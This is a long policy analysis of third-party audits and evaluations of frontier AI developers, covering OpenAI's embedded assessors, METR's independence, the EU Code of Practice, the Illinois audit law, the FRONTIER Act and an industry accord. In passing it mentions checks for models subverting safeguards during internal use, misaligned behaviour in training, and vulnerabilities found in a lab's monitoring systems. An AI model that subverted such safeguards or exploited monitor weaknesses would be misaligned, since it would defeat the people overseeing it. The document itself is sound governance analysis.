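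The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The accounts agree that the employees' contact with outside safety organisations was part of the company's complaint, but disagree over whether that contact broke a rule. An employer is entitled to enforce confidentiality rules, including against people whose views are popular. But if the rules were clear, it is odd that the company's own contact for an investigation says he never learned which one he had broken.

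The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep its commitment to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. In a staff memo, a research leader at OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so the agreement is weak evidence that it did. Written rules for talking to evaluators would be better evidence.

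The dismissals affect publication because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Even evaluators with excellent publication rights will have less to publish if staff are afraid to talk. Balesni also said that during his last week he saw external auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. Given what Altman had publicly promised, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Nobody had a good answer, according to his account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Balesni plainly has a grievance, but unlike Reuters' sources, he put his name to the claim.

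### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI was under pressure because California had just sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed that are public. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions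 affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms closely resemble the ones Anthropic gave METR, so by November OpenAI and Anthropic had reached similar positions on redaction.

OpenAI has tighter control over the information Apollo can gather. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because the data looks bad. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

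The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee's passing remark may be wrong and shouldn't become a published finding unchecked. But combined with the approval list, it makes the programme a poor channel for an employee who wants to tell an assessor something managers would prefer to keep quiet. The private staff interviews in METR's October proposal would have helped with this. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

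The other assessors have smaller assignments:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards). It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less expansive than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. A second, wider assessment of monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
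- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

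None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first duty of an embedded evaluator in Amodei's essay. Apollo's work still counts as an audit because it tests company claims using non-public information, but those claims are about models, not how managers make decisions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. All three dismissed researchers saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's September 12 pledge. thezvi agreed that it fell well short of employee-level access, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement left out the pledge. OpenAI called the programme a first phase, and had not met the pledge as of November. The follow-up work with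 Transluce and METR should show fairly soon whether OpenAI is moving towards it.

### Whether METR is independent enough, and large enough

METR is the only organisation in the top tier at Anthropic and one of OpenAI's four assessors. It investigated the Hugging Face incident and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Public knowledge of what happens inside these two companies therefore depends heavily on one nonprofit, and critics have asked whether it is independent enough for that role.

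The case against METR rests mostly on its relationships with AI companies. It takes no money from them, but it needs their invitations, and its statement about the Hugging Face report shows that it considers the risk of losing those invitations. It also discusses secrets with companies that can choose another evaluator next time. Bak-Coleman criticised the job talks between one of METR's evaluators and Anthropic, which add to the impression that evaluators and developers belong to the same small community.

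METR's best reply is its published work. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. The October review was harsher in places. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write either review. But they show only that METR will criticise a company's reasoning in public. METR has not yet issued a report concluding that either company should stop using a model.

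METR is limited more by the number of jobs it has taken on than by a lack of money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Between late September and early November it published, among other work, a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring systems. One METR employee and one Redwood employee ran the monitoring test in three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that a small team with good access can be useful. In the Hugging Face investigation, late transcripts also seem to have been a bigger obstacle than a shortage of staff.

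A small organisation may find it harder to guard secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a credential for using public models in one, and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers who want tighter control can reasonably cite these incidents as a reason for on-site work and better security, but the incidents don't justify approval rights over what an evaluator writes.

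Dependence on METR would lessen if more evaluators had comparable access. Anthropic said it was in talks with others, including Hugging Face, and OpenAI spread its work across four organisations. But the proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another would increase that dependence if it applied to whole organisations, because there are few qualified groups to divide among the labs. Applying it only to individual staff would protect secrets nearly as well.

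### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. The comparison works well for access, because it shows that a competitive industry with valuable secrets can tolerate outsiders working among its staff, but it works less well for publication.

Bank examiners work for the state. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them over their findings, and it must by law show them its records. In the United States, examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, so examiners have even less freedom to publish than METR has at Anthropic. They don't need that freedom, because a regulator that finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it. METR has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI, so if a company ignores its advice, publication is close to its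 only recourse. The wording of a redaction clause therefore matters much more to METR than it would to a bank examiner.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation on advanced AI require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing. How closely this would resemble bank supervision depends on who appoints the evaluators. If the law only required each company to have evaluators, companies could keep choosing them and negotiating their publication rights in each contract.

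## Refusal under a law: the EU Code of Practice and the Illinois audit requirement

A developer that declines an evaluators' standard such as AEF-1 risks little beyond criticism, but governments can make declining harder. The European Union lets developers of advanced models decline its code of practice, but they must then show that they comply with the underlying law in some other way. Illinois has gone further and will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

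### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires these companies to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Companies must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

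The Act leaves open most of the details of how to do this, so the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to supply them. Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society groups. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

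Signing the Code is voluntary. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a company rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A company that follows neither a code nor the standards must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This resembles the "comply or explain" rules in corporate governance codes, except that the explanation goes to a regulator, which can reject it.

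The Commission explained what it expects from non-signatories in guidelines issued the same month. Non-signatories could, for example, compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They should also expect more requests for information and access to their models, since the Commission will know less about what they do.

### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk. The chapter names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

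Outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and their own information security procedures. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Unlike AEF-1's conditions, these qualifications do not concern money, so much depends on how the Commission interprets the word "independent".

The access terms are more demanding. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. They should also get relevant information about its training data and past test results, and enough computing power to rerun tests. The signatory may not store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission, which matters to groups such as SecureBio that keep some questions private.

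The chapter also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most risks and methods. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of pre-release testing, the longest access that OpenAI gave anyone testing GPT-5 was two to three weeks. OpenAI has signed the Code, and it released GPT-5 five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The shorter access suggests that outsiders can learn less about a company's conduct from its signature than they might assume, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and some tests need less time.

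Developers worry about exposing their models to outside evaluators, who in turn worry about revealing their test questions. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI tested a way to address both concerns on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model answered the questions inside a secure area of a Google Cloud computer that hid each side's material from the other. AVERI then marked the answers and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot was limited because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, Google's own services helped to verify that the secure area was genuine, and the model was small enough to run on a single chip. Still, it weakens the argument that serious outside testing requires handing over secrets.

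A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when it has looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might offer unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable applied, but this would be hard to do quietly more than once or twice because the few qualified groups talk to one another.

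The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin, and the company must have no reason to think it is materially riskier. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference without ever having been evaluated by outsiders, provided that the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company makes the comparison itself. The exemption should mostly help cheaper and smaller models, though, because a developer's new flagship usually beats its old one on benchmarks.

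Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and they have to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or justify not using any. The chapter also requires them to give independent evaluators free access to models after release and bars them from retaliating against evaluators who publish findings responsibly. A company's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when the findings would increase the risk. For released models, this is a firmer protection than Anthropic's lowest tier offers.

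The appendix covers evaluations, not audits. Nobody asks the evaluators to check whether managers followed the company's safety policy when they decided to release a model.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on July 18, 2025 that the company would not sign any part of the Code. He wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said Meta was declining because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

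The complaint about scope has some support as it applies to outside evaluators. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not mention outsiders. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Meta could argue that careful internal testing satisfies the law, and that the Code's drafters made outside testing the default when the law leaves it optional. Kaplan's post named no particular measure, however, so it's unclear whether Meta objected to outside evaluators at all.

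His point about legal uncertainty is harder to assess. Refusing the Code seems to increase uncertainty, because Meta gave up a written route to compliance for one that the Commission judges case by case. But the Code is also somewhat unpredictable. It often requires signatories to match the "state of the art", which keeps changing, and its recitals call for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A cautious lawyer could worry about promising to follow such a text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless signed it. Google did so while complaining publicly that the Act and the Code might slow the development of AI in Europe, so a company could share some of Meta's concerns without refusing.

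The Commission responded that companies which stayed out would still have to prove compliance and might face closer scrutiny.

xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". The European Commission accordingly treats xAI as a signatory for that chapter, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

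xAI adopted the Code's standard on outside evaluation, the part that matters for audits, and Meta did not. Sorting companies only by whether they signed everything can hide this difference. xAI's terms for testing Grok 4 also compared well with the Code, although the company did not name its evaluators. Signing the transparency chapter would not have required it to, because that chapter deals mostly with documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a model.

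### What "alternative adequate means" involves in practice

Neither company has to publish its alternative. The Act only requires them to demonstrate it to the Commission, and Article 78 obliges officials to keep business secrets confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Meta's public silence whether it has given the Commission a thorough account of its testing or very little. Meta's part in METR's risk assessment exercise in early 2026 could reasonably count towards an alternative, but it doesn't commit Meta to having every advanced model tested.

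Timing has also reduced the consequences of refusing. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so Meta's decision carried no risk of a fine for the first year. Models that were on the EU market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, a delay that newer models do not get. Llama 4 and Grok 4 both came out before August 2, 2025.

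The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take into account the company's commitments under a code when setting the fine. Article 92 also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A company that declines to choose an outside evaluator could therefore end up with one the Commission chose, which is probably the Act's strongest incentive for a company like Meta to arrange credible testing of its own.

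Whether this works depends on the Commission having people who can judge the alternatives. When the Code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but warned that they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The chairs backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Refusing to sign could easily be more work than signing if the office is well staffed, but it takes little more than paperwork if the office is too stretched to examine what non-signatories submit.

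Under the EU's design, a developer can still reject the standard, but it has to justify that choice to someone with the power to disagree. The developer may even have a better method, and the Code's recitals recognise alternative approaches that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

### Illinois: an audit that developers can't decline

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Illinois was the first state to require them to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing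 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a summary of each audit.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* listed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers the bill would cover. Meta could decline the European Code, but it has no such choice in Illinois unless it falls outside the law's scope.

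Companies still have some choice over what auditors measure them against. The law firm Akerman explains that the auditors determine whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols", so the standard is mainly the company's own framework rather than AEF-1, the AI Assurance Levels or any other standard written by outsiders. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires a framework to address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. But a company can largely decide how strict its policy on each topic will be.

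Auditing companies against their own frameworks could reward unambitious promises. A company that commits to pausing internal use of a model whenever a monitoring system fails might do far more for safety than one that commits only to "considering appropriate measures", and still get the worse audit because it made a definite promise that it could break. Publishing the frameworks limits the problem a little, since critics can compare them and say which is weaker, but it seems unlikely to remove it.

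A compliance audit also does not assess whether the company's reasoning is sound, which METR examined in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. An Illinois auditor could give Anthropic a clean result for producing the report its framework required, even if the report's argument was weak.

The law's supporters would rightly reply that checking whether companies keep their promises is valuable in itself. In California and New York, readers of a safety framework have no clear way to find out whether the company follows it. The Illinois audit also covers the company's conduct, which the EU Code's outside evaluations mostly don't. A developer operating in both the EU and Illinois might face outside tests of its models under the Code and outside checks of its management under the Illinois law, which together would cover much more than either alone.

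OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, said it would formalise several measures that leading labs already followed voluntarily. A company's support for a rule that binds it is better evidence of shared aims than a press statement, because the company can't quietly drop the rule later, but the evidence isn't very strong here because each company can write its own criteria and hire its own auditor. Industry lobbyists had another reason to favour the bill. CNHI reported that lawmakers were acting at their urging to create a "de facto" national standard by following the laws in New York and California, which would spare companies from meeting fifty different sets of rules.

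AVERI also endorsed the bill. Its director, Miles Brundage, has since suggested paying for large-scale audits through either pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", MINT Lab reported. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors. This may be the law's weakest point, because a company that would rather refuse an audit can look for a lenient auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

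The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, would at least partly address both weaknesses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. For the largest developers, it would add continuing checks by a federally licensed "independent verification organisation".

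| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Question for the outsider | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation adequate? |
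| Who can do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, and in which the developer has none | An organisation with a Commerce Department licence |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months, plus extra assessments on government request |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously |

The verification organisation would judge whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, such as the risk of contributing to the deaths of more than 50 people in a single incident. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own policy, and it is vague, because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small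 chance of disaster. Licence applicants would propose their own methods and benchmarks, and the department would decide whether they were adequate.

The developer would still choose its verifier, but only among licensed ones that had shown their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. This would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might be willing to do the work without such protection, but it would leave the department as almost the only check on careless verifiers.

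Instead of negotiating access, developers would have to hand over unredacted records and make staff available, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. They could impose only reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules. They could redact the public version of a report, but officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the department to review it and decide within 30 days. METR and Apollo have no comparable body to review their disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI.

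A developer could still reject a verifier's recommendations, but it would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not list ignoring a recommendation among the violations that carry a fine, although it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to inform the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

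The bill is not law. It was still before House committees when Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version on November 19, and the full text had not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party audits, so its effect on a state law like the one in Illinois was unclear. The rewritten version would set federal rules as a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. If the current Congress ends in early January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

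## Standards and pledges led by the companies themselves

Developers have also written their own terms for outside checks, sometimes after rejecting terms written by others. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Fourteen months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted a White House accord in which six companies promised to work with external auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body that would accredit auditors.

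### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which the Frontier Model Forum published a few weeks after the Code, sets out how the Forum's members think outside checking should work. It describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. They can apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. They can also provide expertise the company's staff lacks, for example in biosecurity. Outsiders in this third role are doing the company's work rather than checking it, so a company could truthfully report a third-party assessment in which nobody examined any of its claims.

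Some of the guidance is demanding. The Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether hacking exercises measure a real ability to attack or only skill at puzzles, and check whether companies treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were of this kind. A developer that commissioned all the reviews it suggests for every major model would be under serious scrutiny.

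The Forum doesn't ask any developer to do that, though. Its members use outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum considers outsiders most valuable when a model approaches a capability threshold, the point at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model far below the threshold may need only a limited check. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the company decides how close the model is to the threshold, using the same tests an outsider would check. If those tests understate what the model can do, the company will conclude that it needs little outside help when it needs a lot. The EU Code instead requires signatories to use outsiders unless they qualify for an exemption.

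Developers have similar discretion over access. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and model weights. It says a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas SecureBio routinely requests such versions. It also allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the testing teams to do some of the open-ended work, which is surprising in guidance on third parties. The Forum deferred the questions of how to fund assessors and share their findings.

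The Forum said that the document described current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which did not yet exist, and it asked for comments. So it would be unfair to fault the document for failing as a standard. But nobody can check a company's conduct against it, because a company that used no outsiders could reply that they weren't appropriate. This means a developer that cited the document in place of AEF-1 would not be committing itself to anything.

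### The White House accord

The accord came together in about a week. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises Semafor and Politico reports that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, and then discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, where President Trump and six executives signed the accord. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Evaluators don't seem to have been involved.

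The signatories agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Finally, a committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

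The phrase "as intended" presumably means as the company intended. If so, an auditor could pass a company whose controls are weak but work as designed, as in Illinois. The board committee is a better feature. Brundage and colleagues wanted boards to receive the full audit report, and under the accord at least some directors will hear from the auditor and have a duty to act. AEF-1 has no equivalent, because it regulates evaluators and has no authority over a company's directors. The accord includes no commitment to give the public a report.

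Sundar Pichai signed the "super intelligence" safety accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and President Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which doesn't give their reasons.

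These companies should be classed as silent rather than as refusing. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, which hardly describes AMD or Palantir. It fits Microsoft and Amazon better because both develop models and sell access to other companies' models, so their absence matters more. But it isn't clear whether anyone asked them to sign, and Microsoft is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it has no general objection to joint work on safety. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could join.

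The text leaves most practical questions about auditors open. It requires independence without defining it, so it doesn't obviously rule out a firm like Accenture, which has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products. But a definition that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might leave hardly anyone to hire. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that competent evaluators will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR, for instance, has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

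The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. It sets no minimum time for the work. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four. AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary, but either length would satisfy the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties. It acknowledges that "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops, but it doesn't call for legislation now.

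### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised that by the end of 2026 it would set up its own safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it plans to introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

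These dates make the accord easier to check, because from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. They also come before the first audits under the Illinois law, which aren't due until 2028. But as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 could start in the spring and report in 2028 without the company missing a deadline.

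The order of the dates is also odd. A month before the minimum standards for their controls have to exist, the companies will hire auditors to assess those controls. The gap could help if the auditors get to comment on the standards before the companies adopt them. Otherwise, the auditors will have to work out what to measure after taking the job.

Some companies may already be able to claim that they have met the first deadline. OpenAI could point to its four embedded assessors, and Anthropic to METR and Faculty. METR takes no payment from AI companies, however, so "hire" describes its role poorly. Neither company has to treat its existing evaluators as the auditor that the accord requires. SpaceXAI's answer may be more informative, because the company named no outside evaluators when it described its testing of Grok 4.

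### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He suggested that it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American brokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that the proposal led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that began before Amodei's September essay.

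The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, provisionally named the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" (SAFA), appears not to have launched. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited anonymous sources who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan on September 28. All the design details below come from the anonymous sources, and the companies may have changed them since.

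The companies had first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further. Zuckerberg and Huang later helped to write the accord. It closely follows Meta's position that each company should take responsibility for its own products, and states the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

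SAFA would go further than the accord. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. It would also accredit auditors, which would begin to settle who counts as an auditor. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources to do enough testing, and nobody had decided how SAFA and the center would divide the work.

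The companies' candidates to lead the body included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people under consideration had not yet been formally approached. Barnes would bring an evaluator's view into the drafting. But she is also METR's chief executive, so she would be advising a body that accredits METR and its competitors, on behalf of companies that METR assesses.

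SAFA as currently planned would have less authority than FINRA, to which it has been compared. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA. SAFA would have voluntary members and no public supervisor, so a company that disliked one of its rulings could presumably leave. Hassabis's original proposal for a US-backed body was closer to FINRA on this point. Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, though its standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

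### How the terms compare

AEF-1 is the obvious independent standard to set beside these documents, although evaluators wrote it and it serves their interests too.

| | Frontier Model Forum guidance | White House accord | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Industry body | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Evaluators |
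| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses, looking for expertise and good security | Each company chooses; "independent" has no definition | SAFA would accredit auditors; no report on who would pick among them | The developer chooses, but can't control the evaluator; the evaluator discloses conflicts |
| Access | Minimum necessary, varying by task | Not specified | Not reported | No fixed depth; the evaluator discloses what it had and whether it was enough |
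| Publication | Left to future work | Reports go to a board committee; no public report | Rules planned for incident reports; none reported for audit findings | The evaluator controls the analysis and write-up, with exceptions for secrets and dangerous details |
| Sanctions | None | None | None reported | None |

In fairness to the companies, the evaluators' standard has no penalties either, as the last row shows. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including mandatory fixes and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. None of the four provides mandatory fixes that an outsider could enforce. Unlike the accord, AEF-1 gives outsiders a way to learn about a failure, so publication is the biggest difference between them, as it was in the dispute over embedded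 evaluators.

### Whether companies should write the rules

Companies know things that outside drafters don't. The Forum's advice on replication covers problems that are hard to notice without having run many tests, such as small changes in a prompt altering a model's score. Outsiders can learn some of this by consulting company staff, as McCaslin and colleagues did for STREAM, so expertise is a better argument for involving companies than for letting them write the standards.

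The argument from speed is stronger. The EU Code took nine months to write, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The accord took a week and had deadlines two months later. But AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* puts the accord at 308 words, which are quicker to write than a code with detailed appendices, and the signatories skipped the questions that take longer to settle.

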